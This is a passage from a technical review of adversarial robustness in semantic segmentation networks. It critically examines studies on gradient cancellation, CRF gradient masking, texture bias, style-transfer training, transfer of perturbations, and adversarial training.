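An attacker faces competing demands when one perturbation must fool many crops or change many labels in a single prediction. If those demands conflict often enough, dense outputs make a network more robust, as Metzen and colleagues had presumed before their universal perturbations worked. Some researchers also argue that a network becomes more robust when it makes neighbouring labels agree, either in an explicit final step or through its ordinary use of context.

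### When gradients cancel

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, formalized the first argument as a theorem. They treat each pixel, or each task in a network that performs several, as an output with its own loss. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. For very small perturbations, this is proportional to the size of the loss gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) had already found in experiments that gradient size closely tracks vulnerability.

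Let $r_i$ be the gradient of output $i$'s loss with respect to the image. An attacker who targets $M$ outputs equally follows the average gradient $R=\frac1M\sum_i r_i$, in which gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between $r_i$ and $r_j$, meaning their covariance divided by the variance of a single gradient. By the theorem, vulnerability then scales with

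$$\frac1M\sqrt{M+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}}$$

The formula follows from expanding the square of the average. If every gradient has mean zero and mean squared length $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|_2^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{M^2}\Big(M+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\Big)$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and taking the square root gives the theorem's expression.

The algebra is right, but the stated assumptions need correcting. The theorem requires the gradients to be independent and identically distributed, but independent gradients would have no covariance. Assuming equal variance instead would be enough. Mao and colleagues justify the zero mean by saying that the network has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, not the image. The calculation also gives the root-mean-square length of the gradient, which is an upper bound on the average length used in the definition.

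If every pair of gradients has the same correlation $\rho$, the expression simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

With 100 outputs and a correlation of 0.1, this is $\sqrt{(1+9.9)/100}=\sqrt{0.109}\approx0.33$, so the averaged gradient is about a third as long as the gradient for a single output. To first order, an attacker would need roughly three times the perturbation to raise the average loss by the same amount. With no correlation, the ratio would be 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, adding more outputs hardly helps, because the ratio never falls below $\sqrt\rho$, or about 0.32.

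### Why a chosen region gets little protection

The theorem limits the average loss over the outputs that the attacker targets. An attacker who wants to change only one of the hundred outputs can leave the other 99 out of the loss, so the gradient keeps its full length. For ten outputs with a correlation of 0.1, the relative length is 0.44. The outputs for a pedestrian's neighbouring pixels depend on nearly the same part of the image, so their gradients are probably much more alike. With a correlation of 0.8, the relative length for ten outputs is 0.91, and attacking the group is almost as easy as attacking one pixel. An attacker who also wants to preserve the predictions for the rest of the scene has to include them in the loss, but pixels that already have the desired label need little weight.

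A limit on the average loss doesn't guarantee that many pixels keep their labels, either. A pixel changes label once its loss has risen far enough, and in ordinary networks a small rise is often enough. The PSPNet that mislabelled 99% of an image with a perturbation of about 0.28/255 had over two million outputs if it processed the image at full resolution.

Mao and colleagues say their analysis explains why segmentation is inherently more robust than classification, but the theorem compares attacks on few and many outputs of the same network. A single output's gradient could have a very different length in a classifier than in a segmentation network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* also proves that, before training, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows with the square root of the number of input values. Segmentation networks usually process large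 images, which could offset some of the benefit of having many outputs.

A stronger version of the argument counts predictions instead of averaging losses. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) studies networks that label the nodes of a graph. Changing some labels may require the attacker to insert a particular edge, while changing others may require leaving it out. The method uses such conflicts to prove that any single perturbation will leave at least a certain number of labels unchanged. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other models, including those for image segmentation. These guarantees are much stronger than a first-order estimate, but they don't specify which labels survive, so an attack may still change a pedestrian's labels.

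### Experiments with more pixels and more tasks

Mao and colleagues tested the theorem on a trained DRN by attacking random subsets of its output pixels on Cityscapes. As the subset grew, the gradient became shorter and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose, so small subsets were easier to attack than large ones. The gains were fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to be far apart and less correlated, which agrees with the theorem.

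They then trained networks on several tasks, with a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each task. Under a PGD attack on all tasks at once, the best multitask Cityscapes network had a segmentation mIoU of 16.36%, compared with 15.75% for a network trained only on segmentation. This comparison favours the multitask network because the attacker has to divide the same budget between more tasks.

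Attacking only the main task is more informative. The theorem predicts no benefit from multitask training in that case, since the attacker ignores the other tasks and nothing cancels, but the multitask networks still did slightly better. After 100 iterations of PGD at 4/255, mIoU was 10.15% for the single-task network and 11.22% for a multitask version. Under the Houdini attack, the scores were 5.04% and 6.24%. For depth estimation, 100 iterations of PGD raised the average error from 1.80 to 10.8 in the single-task network and from 1.79 to 9.69 in one that also learned segmentation.

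The largest test used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks, one for every ordered pair of 11 tasks, and attacked the main task of each with 50 iterations of PGD at 4/255. By their count, 90 of the 110 did better than the corresponding single-task network, though their table shows 88. The average relative improvement was about 10%. Segmentation benefited from every partner task, most of all from depth estimation, which raised its mIoU from 13.4% to 19.3%. Networks whose main task was to reconstruct the image became slightly less robust on average.

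These figures probably overstate the benefit of multitask training. Mao and colleagues trained each pair with two different weights for the second task and kept the more robust version, but made no such selection for the single-task baseline. The second task also adds labels to a fairly small training set of fewer than 10,000 images, and the extra labels alone could help. If the gain is real, it most likely comes from a change in the features the shared encoder learns.

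### Conditional random fields

Some older segmentation networks end with a conditional random field (CRF), a step that adjusts the labels so that similar pixels tend to agree. DenseCRF, the most common kind, links every pair of pixels with a strength

$$k_{ij}=w_1\,G(d_{ij},\theta_1)\,G(c_{ij},\theta_2)+w_2\,G(d_{ij},\theta_3)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, $c_{ij}$ is the difference between their colours, and $G(z,\theta)=e^{-z^2/\theta}$ shrinks as $z$ grows. The bandwidths $\theta$ set how quickly the link weakens as the pixels become further apart or less alike in colour. Finding the best labelling exactly is too slow, so these networks use mean-field inference, which repeatedly updates each pixel's class probabilities using those of the others. In its simplest form, the update is

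$$Q_i(l)\propto\exp\Big(u_{il}+\sum_{j\ne i}k_{ij}\,Q_j(l)\Big)$$

$Q_i(l)$ is the probability of class $l$ at pixel $i$, and $u_{il}$ is the network's original score.

A CRF smooths the labels, so it might remove the damage done by a perturbation, which usually looks like fine noise. Arnab and colleagues tested this in 2018 by comparing FCN8s, a plain fully convolutional network, with CRF-RNN, which adds mean-field inference to FCN8s as a final layer. On Pascal VOC, CRF-RNN was markedly more robust to untargeted attacks, both single-step and iterated.

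Arnab and colleagues found that robustness rose with the network's confidence. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% in CRF-RNN and 95.2% in FCN8s. Smoothing did not explain the robustness, because increasing the bandwidths, which makes the labels smoother, did not make the network more robust.

The update formula can raise a pixel's confidence even when its neighbours contribute no new evidence about the image. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 2 in the original scores, which gives it a probability of 0.88. If the pixel's links add up to 3 and its neighbours have the same probabilities, one update increases the lead to 4.3 and the probability to 0.986. A second update raises the probability to 0.993. Over the two updates, the size of the cross-entropy gradient at the correct class, $1-p_y$, falls from 0.12 to 0.007.

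Arnab and colleagues conclude that the small gradients weaken the attack, a case of gradient masking. This can't fully explain the effect, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which wouldn't change if every pixel's gradient shrank equally. The shrinkage is probably uneven. A correctly labelled pixel with a probability of 0.6 has 40 times as much influence on the gradient as one at 0.99, so the attack concentrates on the few uncertain pixels. Some gradients may also become too small for the computer to represent accurately.

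Two further attacks exposed the masking:

- Perturbations computed with FGSM on FCN8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without, so this reversal is a strong sign of masking.
- Targeted attacks towards the least likely class were about equally effective on both networks. The loss for that class is high when the network is confident in another, so the gradient remains strong.

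Adding a CRF to DeepLab v2 after training gave the same pattern. The apparent robustness is therefore mostly limited to untargeted attacks through the CRF. Such attacks give only a loose upper bound on CRF-RNN's robustness, and the transferred attack gives a tighter one. Even that bound may be too high, since the transferred attack was computed on a different network and took a single step. CRFs have become rare in newer designs, but any network that is very confident in its predictions could mask gradients in the same way.

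### Several scales at once

The most robust network in the comparison by Arnab and colleagues was the multiscale version of DeepLab v2. It processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. The table gives the percentage of clean mIoU that remained on Pascal VOC after a targeted, iterative attack with a budget of 8/255.

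| Scales the network uses | Attack computed at 50% | Attack computed at 100% | Attack computed at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three | 99.6 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A perturbation computed at one scale has almost no effect at another, so the multiscale network easily withstands an attack computed at a single scale. But an attack computed at all three scales lowers its score to 21.5%, not far above the single-scale network's 15.5%. FCN8s behaved similarly when Arnab and colleagues added the other scales only at test time, so the effect doesn't depend on multiscale training.

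Part of the remaining gap may come from how the network combines the scales. It keeps only the most confident prediction at each pixel, so the gradient there reaches just one of the three scales. When Arnab and colleagues averaged the predictions instead, the same attack lowered the score to 16.7%. An untargeted attack on the averaging version left the score at 37.7%, so the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of architecture. The iterated attacks also ran for only 10 steps at this budget, far fewer than later work found necessary.

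Other random changes to the image gave the same result. Applying random JPEG compression to the image first raised the multiscale network's mIoU under attack from 15.5% to 47.7%, and random blurring raised it to 43.5%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the image at each step, mIoU fell back to 19.7% and 18.4% respectively. Processing an image in several ways is therefore a good defence only against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

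### Model size

Earlier work on classifiers found that small networks were the most vulnerable, but Arnab and colleagues found no such pattern in segmentation. The table shows the percentage of its clean mIoU that each network kept on Cityscapes under an untargeted, iterated attack, calculated from their absolute scores.

| Network | Parameters (MB) | Clean mIoU | Kept at 1/255 | Kept at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
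| E-Net | 1.5 | 53.4 | 42 | 11 |
| ICNet | 30.1 | 56.5 | 55 | 13 |
| PSPNet | 260.2 | 74.4 | 54 | 12 |
| FCN8s | 512.5 | 62.1 | 50 | 9 |
| Dilated-Net | 512.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 8 |

ICNet, which has about 6% as many parameters as Dilated-Net, kept the largest share at both budgets. Arnab and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, may matter more than size. Only the three smallest of the five networks have them. The earlier classifier studies changed only the number of filters within one design, but these networks differ in almost everything, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

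The iterated attack was also weak at large budgets. At 16/255 it reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 5.7%, while a single step of FGSM reduced it to 2.8%. The iterated attack could have reached the same perturbed image as the single step, so it was failing to find stronger perturbations. Arnab and colleagues instead suspected an unusual property of Cityscapes.

### EroSeg and the smoothing of perturbations

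*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* revives the idea that neighbouring pixels protect each other, but without a CRF. It calls this effect perturbation smoothing and proposes that low-confidence pixels are the weak points. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with those pixels and gradually extends to higher-confidence ones.

At first, EroSeg attacks only pixels that the network labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8. At iteration $t$, the confidence limit becomes

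$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t},\qquad \tau_0=0.8,\quad \beta=0.8$$

The loss is cross-entropy over the selected pixels, weighted 0.7 for foreground classes and 0.3 for the background. The idea is that once the weak pixels change label, they stop supporting their neighbours, and the error spreads.

These formulas do not use a pixel's position or its neighbours. EroSeg spreads from low-confidence to high-confidence pixels, which resembles spreading across the image only where confidence rises smoothly away from object borders. The spreading is also brief, as the limit is 0.91 after one iteration, 0.96 after two, 0.98 after three and above 0.9999 by the tenth. From then on, EroSeg is close to the masked cross-entropy attack of Croce and colleagues with extra weight on the foreground.

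On Pascal VOC, EroSeg lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3 and PSPNet more than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the 2025 attack RP-PGD did, at every number of iterations from 3 to 50. After ten iterations, mIoU was below 3%. The comparison doesn't include masked cross-entropy, the attack EroSeg most resembles. The paper lists a setting $\alpha=0.001$ without defining it. If this is the step size on a colour scale from 0 to 1, ten iterations could change a colour value by at most 0.01, well below the allowed 0.031. The comparison at low iteration counts would then mostly show which attack lowers mIoU fastest at the start.

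EroSeg-AT uses the attack for adversarial training. Its networks had the highest mIoU in every test, averaging 30.9% when trained with three attack iterations and 34.0% with seven. The paper compares these figures with 28.65% and 31.53%, which are averages over four existing methods. The best of the four, training with RP-PGD, averaged 29.8% and 32.7%, so EroSeg-AT leads it by just over one point.

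Some of that lead comes from higher accuracy on clean images. After seven-iteration training on Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3 scored 71.5% on clean images with EroSeg training and 65.8% with PGD training. Under a 20-iteration PGD attack, the scores were 26.6% and 25.1%, so the PGD-trained network kept a slightly larger share of its clean score. The same was true of PSPNet on Cityscapes. Higher accuracy under attack is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean that training has fixed a weakness specific to context. The strongest attack in this evaluation used 20 iterations of PGD, which earlier results suggest is too few.

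Two preliminary experiments motivate the claims about weak pixels and smoothing, and both have simpler explanations. In one, attacking only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. The cross-entropy gradient is zero at that confidence, so the attack gets almost no gradient from those pixels, whether or not they are robust. In the other, attacking only the foreground lowered mIoU more than attacking every pixel. On Pascal VOC, 20 of the 21 classes are foreground but most pixels are usually background, so an attack that ignores the background can concentrate on nearly all the classes that determine the score.

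None of the experiments changes how much context the network uses, so they can't isolate the effect of contextual smoothing. The tests of EroSeg's settings vary how fast the confidence limit rises, but they never compare this gradual start with attacking all the correct pixels from the beginning, which would show whether spreading matters. To test smoothing itself, researchers could perturb a small region, leave its surroundings clean, and measure how many labels inside it survive in networks with and without a context module. If clean surroundings repair local errors, more labels should survive in the networks with the module.

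## Reliance on texture and other non-robust features

The non-robust feature explanation concerns the patterns a network uses to label pixels. If a small perturbation can reverse those patterns, the network will be fragile however it combines them. The explanations based on context, consistency and many outputs instead concern how a network combines evidence from different places.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

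Ilyas and colleagues set out this account in 2019 for image classifiers. In their simplest case there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

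$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct class, but a small perturbation can change it enough to mislead the network. Suppose that road and pavement differ by 0.2 in average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.02 in the contrast of their fine grain. Both differences help to tell them apart. A perturbation of up to 8/255, about 0.03 per colour value, can replace one grain with the other but can close only a small part of the gap in brightness. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour brightness over grain.

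Two experiments on classifiers supported the account. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. A new network trained normally on this set became somewhat robust. In the second, they perturbed each image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary images. The second experiment could be adapted to segmentation by pairing each perturbed image with the attacker's label map.

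The account predicts that a segmentation network's robustness depends on which features it learns. It also predicts that networks trained separately on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation computed on one should fool the others. Researchers have at least partly tested both predictions.

Most work on the first prediction studies texture, which is easier to manipulate than non-robust features in general but is only a rough proxy for them. Some textures, such as brickwork, survive any faint perturbation, and some shape cues, such as low-contrast edges, are easy to erase. Evidence from classifiers is mixed. Adversarial training makes convolutional classifiers rely more on shape, but training on edge maps has the same effect without making them more robust to ordinary corruptions.

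### Measuring reliance on texture and shape

The standard test for texture bias in classifiers uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and records which animal the classifier chooses. This is awkward for segmentation because each image contains many objects. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) instead make two altered copies of a dataset, one without texture and one without shape, and compare a network's mIoU on them.

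Edge-enhancing diffusion removes the texture. It lets colours spread through the image like heat, at full speed along edges but more slowly across them. The relative speed across an edge is

$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|\nabla u_\sigma|^2/\kappa^2}}$$

where $\nabla u_\sigma$ is the gradient of a slightly blurred copy of the image and $\kappa$ sets how much contrast counts as an edge. If the gradient is $0.3\kappa$, as it might be in faint texture, $g$ is 0.96 and the colours mix almost equally in all directions. At $3\kappa$ it is 0.32, and at $10\kappa$ it is 0.10. After 5,792 small steps, objects have become smooth areas of colour with most of their outlines intact.

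Voronoi shuffling removes object shapes from an image. It picks random points and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, which divides the image into irregular cells. It then fills each cell with a piece of the same image from a random position and rearranges the labels to match. The resulting image keeps real textures but only fragments of the original outlines.

If $Q_S$ is the mIoU on the diffused images and $Q_T$ the mIoU on the shuffled ones, the shape score is

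$$S=\frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over a set of reference networks. For example, an ordinary DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes had an mIoU of 19.90% on diffused images and 29.83% on shuffled ones. The reference averages were 25.99% and 36.43%, so the two normalised values are $19.90/25.99\approx0.766$ and $29.83/36.43\approx0.819$, and the score is

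$$\frac{0.766}{0.766+0.819}\approx0.48$$

Heinert and colleagues interpret a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape and one below 0.5 as a bias towards texture. Because of the normalisation, however, 0.5 marks the balance typical of the reference networks. The score can also rise just because a network gets worse on shuffled images. Shuffling destroys context as well as shape, since a piece of road may end up surrounded by sky. A network that depends heavily on context would therefore do badly on shuffled images, and this would be misread as reliance on shape.

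On Cityscapes, the three transformers in the main results scored between 0.57 and 0.65, while four convolutional networks scored between 0.37 (PSPNet) and 0.48. Mask2Former, which appears with both kinds of backbone, scored 0.57 with Swin and 0.48 with ResNet-101. On ADE20K the order reversed, with 0.50 for Swin and 0.52 for ResNet-101, so the backbone's effect on the score depends on the dataset.

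Heinert and colleagues found that networks with higher shape scores tended to be more robust to ordinary corruptions, with rank correlations of up to 0.81 on Cityscapes and 0.75 on ADE20K. One exception was high-pass filtering, which keeps mainly fine detail and for which the correlation on Cityscapes was close to zero. They did not test attacks, and it would be unsafe to assume the result extends to them, because in the benchmark of 76 segmentation networks, transformers had an advantage under corruption but not under attack.

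### What a network can learn from each cue

A shape score measures which cues a trained network uses, and these may differ from the cues it could have learned to use. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on datasets that contained only some of the cues. They then tested the networks on ordinary images from Cityscapes, PASCAL Context (varied indoor and outdoor scenes) and the CARLA simulator.

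The texture-only images consist of random Voronoi cells filled with pieces of mosaics, each stitched together from patches of a single class. Shape is isolated with edge maps or with diffused images, which also retain colour. In the CARLA simulator, shape can instead be isolated by giving every surface the same grey checkerboard texture. For colour, the images are left unchanged, but the network uses only 1×1 convolutions, so it processes each pixel separately.

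Neither shape nor texture was clearly the better cue to learn from. Shape and colour together, without texture, worked surprisingly well. Networks trained on shape did better on small objects and at object borders. The ranking of the cues was almost the same for a convolutional DeepLabV3 and a SegFormer, so the differences in shape score between convolutional networks and transformers probably reflect what they learn when all the cues are available.

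Texture is therefore less necessary for segmentation than one would infer from the ordinary networks' results on diffused images. If reliance on fragile texture were the main cause of vulnerability, training a network on images without it should make the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

### Training on repainted images

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* tests both this idea and a second one, which is to keep texture in the training images but make it misleading. The method divides each photograph into Voronoi cells and repaints some or all of them in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The labels stay the same, so the network has to recognise a car even when its surface looks like brushwork.

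The repainting uses adaptive instance normalisation. An encoder made from the early layers of a trained classifier converts the photograph $c$ and the painting $s$ into feature maps $f(c)$ and $f(s)$. Each channel of the photograph's features then takes on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's:

$$z=\sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s))$$

If a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 11. The same formula applies at every position, so when a decoder turns the result back into an image, the scene keeps its layout but takes much of its texture and colour from the painting.

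The researchers trained DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone and the small SegFormer-B1 on Cityscapes, three times for each kind of training data. All training started from scratch, which rules out differences due to pretraining. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at strengths from 2 to 32 (presumably out of 255), using both an untargeted attack and one targeted at the least likely class. Repainting lowers accuracy on clean images, so the researchers reported relative accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

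Training on repainted images raised relative accuracy by up to 58.07% under the untargeted attack and up to 60.64% under the targeted one. These gains appear to be relative increases, not percentage points. If so, a 58.07% gain would raise relative accuracy from 0.50 to 0.79.

The table gives the results for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, with mIoU in percent. The last column compares FGSM robustness in words because the paper plots those results without listing the values.

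| Training images | Clean mIoU | Without texture | Without shape | Shape score | Robustness to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 0.48 | Baseline |
| 16 cells, 25% repainted | 71.9 | 25.5 | 23.3 | 0.61 | Among the highest |
| 16 cells, 50% repainted | 71.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 0.66 | Among the highest |
| 16 cells, 75% repainted | 66.2 | 30.0 | 19.6 | 0.68 | Above baseline |
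| 16 cells, all repainted | 63.4 | 41.4 | 15.9 | 0.79 | Above baseline |
| Whole image in one style | 59.9 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 0.77 | Below baseline |
| Mild diffusion | 52.4 | 56.2 | 15.1 | 0.84 | Lowest |
| Strong diffusion | 45.6 | 50.3 | 11.7 | 0.86 | Lowest |

SegFormer started with a higher shape score of 0.65. Every version trained on repainted images was more robust than the ordinary one, and the number of cells made little difference under the untargeted attack. The versions trained on diffused images were again the least robust.

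The researchers tested only DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL Context and ran no attacks, so the abstract's claim that the results hold on both datasets applies to texture bias but not to adversarial robustness. Repainting raised the shape score there too, but clean mIoU fell from 52.3% to 36–40%. With one style per image, IoU fell by only 2 points for bicycles but by 22 for sheep, perhaps because the network had recognised sheep mainly by their wool.

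### Why a preference for shape doesn't explain the gain

The networks in each comparison share an architecture, so the differences in robustness must come from what they learned. This supports the first prediction in its general form, at least for a weak attack, but not the more specific claim that relying on shape makes a network robust. The most robust versions of DeepLabV3+ had shape scores of 0.61 and 0.66, and the least robust had 0.84 and 0.86. Repainting the whole image in one style gave a shape score of 0.77 and made the network less robust than ordinary training, while repainting 16 cells separately gave a nearly equal score, 0.79, and made it more robust.

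The result for diffused images is the hardest to reconcile with a texture explanation. Networks trained on these images, which contain almost no fine texture, had little chance to learn it as a useful feature, yet they were the most fragile of all. Their weakness may come from other features, such as faint colour differences, or from how they respond to unfamiliar patterns. Training on smooth images doesn't teach a network to suppress fine patterns, so its response to them could be almost arbitrary. Repainted images are full of strong textures that don't predict the class, so training on them should teach the network to ignore such patterns.

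The results for ordinary corruptions fit this second possibility. Training on partly repainted images made DeepLabV3+ much more robust to random noise, and the gain was about as large as with fully repainted images. Training on diffused images helped most against blur, which adds no fine patterns. If this explanation is right, repainting helps because it exposes the network to misleading texture, and the higher shape score is largely a side effect.

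The comparison puts the diffusion-trained networks at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers attacked them on ordinary photographs and their training included none. Many of their correct labels may have been only narrowly correct, and so easy to change. Attacking them on diffused images would remove this disadvantage. Partial repainting may have worked better than full repainting for a similar reason, since the partly repainted images still contained ordinary texture.

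The use of FGSM is a larger problem. The SegFormer versions trained on repainted images kept about 80% of their clean accuracy under the untargeted attack, and this barely changed as the perturbation grew to the largest size. Under the targeted attack, relative accuracy even rose with larger perturbations. A larger perturbation limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an effective attack should never do worse when the limit is raised. The researchers suggest that FGSM's single step overshoots. Almost all of the 76 networks in the benchmark failed at 8/255 under attacks of 20 iterations. It is therefore much more likely that FGSM missed the damaging perturbations than that training on repainted images protected a network at 32/255.

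Some of the gain may survive stronger attacks, but the published results can't show how much. An iterated attack such as SEA could measure this, provided the test includes budgets well below 1/255, where ordinary networks still keep some accuracy. The test should also report mIoU, because relative accuracy can hide losses in rare classes. On clean images, repainting all 16 cells lowered DeepLabV3+'s intersection over union from 98.0% to 96.8% for road, but from 59.7% to 33.9% for motorcycles.

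### Whether perturbations transfer

The second prediction is that separately trained networks share fragile features and so share weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite in 2018. They trained three copies of a DRN from different starting weights, then computed perturbations that made one copy assign the intended labels to at least 96% of the targeted pixels. The perturbations rarely worked on the other two. Tests with a second DRN and with DLA, on both Cityscapes and BDD100K, gave similar results.

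As a control, they trained classifiers with the same architectures and found that perturbations did transfer between those. They concluded that low transfer is a property of segmentation and suggested that each network captures spatial context differently. But the control also differed in its data and in the goal of the attack. The classifiers were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images, and each attack had to change only one label. The segmentation attacks had to reproduce a whole label map, such as the drawing of Hello Kitty. A second network could fail to produce the drawing and still mislabel most of the street, but a score based on agreement with the drawing wouldn't measure those errors.

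Metzen and colleagues had already seen this difference in 2017, when their universal perturbation ruined PSPNet's predictions without producing the intended label map.

*SegTrans* tests how well untargeted attacks at 8/255 transfer between convolutional networks. It measures the drop in mIoU in percentage points, which it calls attack success rate, instead of agreement with a target. On Pascal VOC, plain PGD perturbations computed on an FCN lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ from 75.6% to 37.7% and that of PSPNet from 71.5% to 47.8%. In a related test, random noise lowered mIoU by only about 2.5 points. Ordinary perturbations therefore do transfer between segmentation networks, if transfer means causing errors.

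The paper's own attack is designed to transfer better. It divides the image into 16 equal rectangles, keeps one small region in each and blacks out everything else. With regions 32 pixels wide, the network sees only 16,384 pixels of the image at a time, less than 1% of a full-size Cityscapes photograph. Each iteration adds up the gradients from five such selections:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\nabla_\delta\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

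Here $m_j$ is the mask for the $j$th selection and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy. This is meant to keep the perturbation from depending on how one network uses the whole scene.

The full results show which networks share weaknesses. The table gives the mIoU of a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone on Pascal VOC after each attack, calculated from the reported drops. Its clean mIoU was 71.5%. The perturbations were computed on other networks, except in the entry for PSPNet with ResNet-50, which is a direct attack.

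| Network used to compute the attack | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 28.4 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| PSPNet | 32.0 | 5.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepLabV1 | 26.7 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 40.2 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Attacks transfer far better between networks that share a backbone than between networks that share the layers that gather context. A perturbation computed on an FCN with ResNet-50 left the target PSPNet with 1.7%, while one computed on a PSPNet with MobileNet left it with 32.0%. The paper says that the choice of network for computing the attack has little impact, which doesn't fit these figures. The FCN attack also did more damage than a direct attack on the target, so the direct attack did not find the worst perturbation.

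This pattern suggests that the shared weakness lies in the encoder's features, as the non-robust feature account would predict. Another possible explanation is shared pretraining, since segmentation networks usually start from a backbone pretrained on classification. If the ResNet-50 versions all started from the same pretrained weights, they may have inherited the same fragile features instead of each learning them from the data. Xiao and colleagues' copies had different starting weights, and their perturbations rarely transferred. Repeating the tests with independently pretrained backbones would show whether the fragile features were inherited or learned separately.

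This objection applies less to the MobileNet figures, because MobileNet's layers differ from a ResNet's and can't share the same weights. Perturbations computed on MobileNet networks still lowered PSPNet's mIoU by 31 to 45 points. Networks with different encoders therefore share some, but not all, of their weaknesses.

Part of the new attack's advantage over PGD may come from larger perturbations. Both attacks limit changes to 8/255 per colour value, but the reported image quality figures correspond to typical changes of about 7.5/255 for the new attack and 3.3/255 for PGD. Dynamic scaling, a 2021 method by Gu and colleagues that varies the image size during the attack, allows a fairer comparison because its perturbations were no larger than PGD's. When computed on three other networks, its perturbations lowered PSPNet's mIoU on Pascal VOC by an average of 30 points, compared with 21 for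 PGD. Perturbations evidently transfer poorly in part because they are tuned to one image scale.

Arnab and colleagues found an extreme case of this tuning, in which a perturbation computed at one scale had almost no effect on the same weights at another. Two networks could therefore have identical features and still appear to share no weakness. This makes failure to transfer only weak evidence against shared fragile features. Successful transfer is also limited evidence for them, since a perturbation could disrupt two networks for different reasons.

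Testing whether a chosen label transfers between networks would be more informative. If networks associate the same faint pattern with "road", a perturbation that makes one network label a car as road should make others do the same. Requiring a whole label map to transfer is too demanding. A better test would relabel one class, vary the image scale during the attack, and count both the pixels that take the chosen label and those that take any other wrong label. It should also include transformers, because all the networks in these two transfer studies are convolutional.

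## What adversarial training and certification show

Attacks transfer most easily between segmentation networks with the same backbone, possibly because these networks inherit the same fragile features from a pretrained classifier. Researchers can test this by adversarially training the backbone before they train the network to segment. Adversarial training is also the main practical defence, although several published versions turned out to give no protection. Certification proves a limit on the damage that any perturbation of a given size can do.

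### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack on the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With $k$ attack steps, training takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as usual, so the methods below use between two and seven steps.

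Such a short attack only approximates the maximum. A network can therefore reach a low training loss either by becoming stable or by becoming hard to fool in a few steps, and only stability protects it from a longer attack.

### Training on half-perturbed batches

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made the first detailed study of adversarial training for segmentation in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They perturbed half of the images in each batch with a three-step attack and left the other half clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

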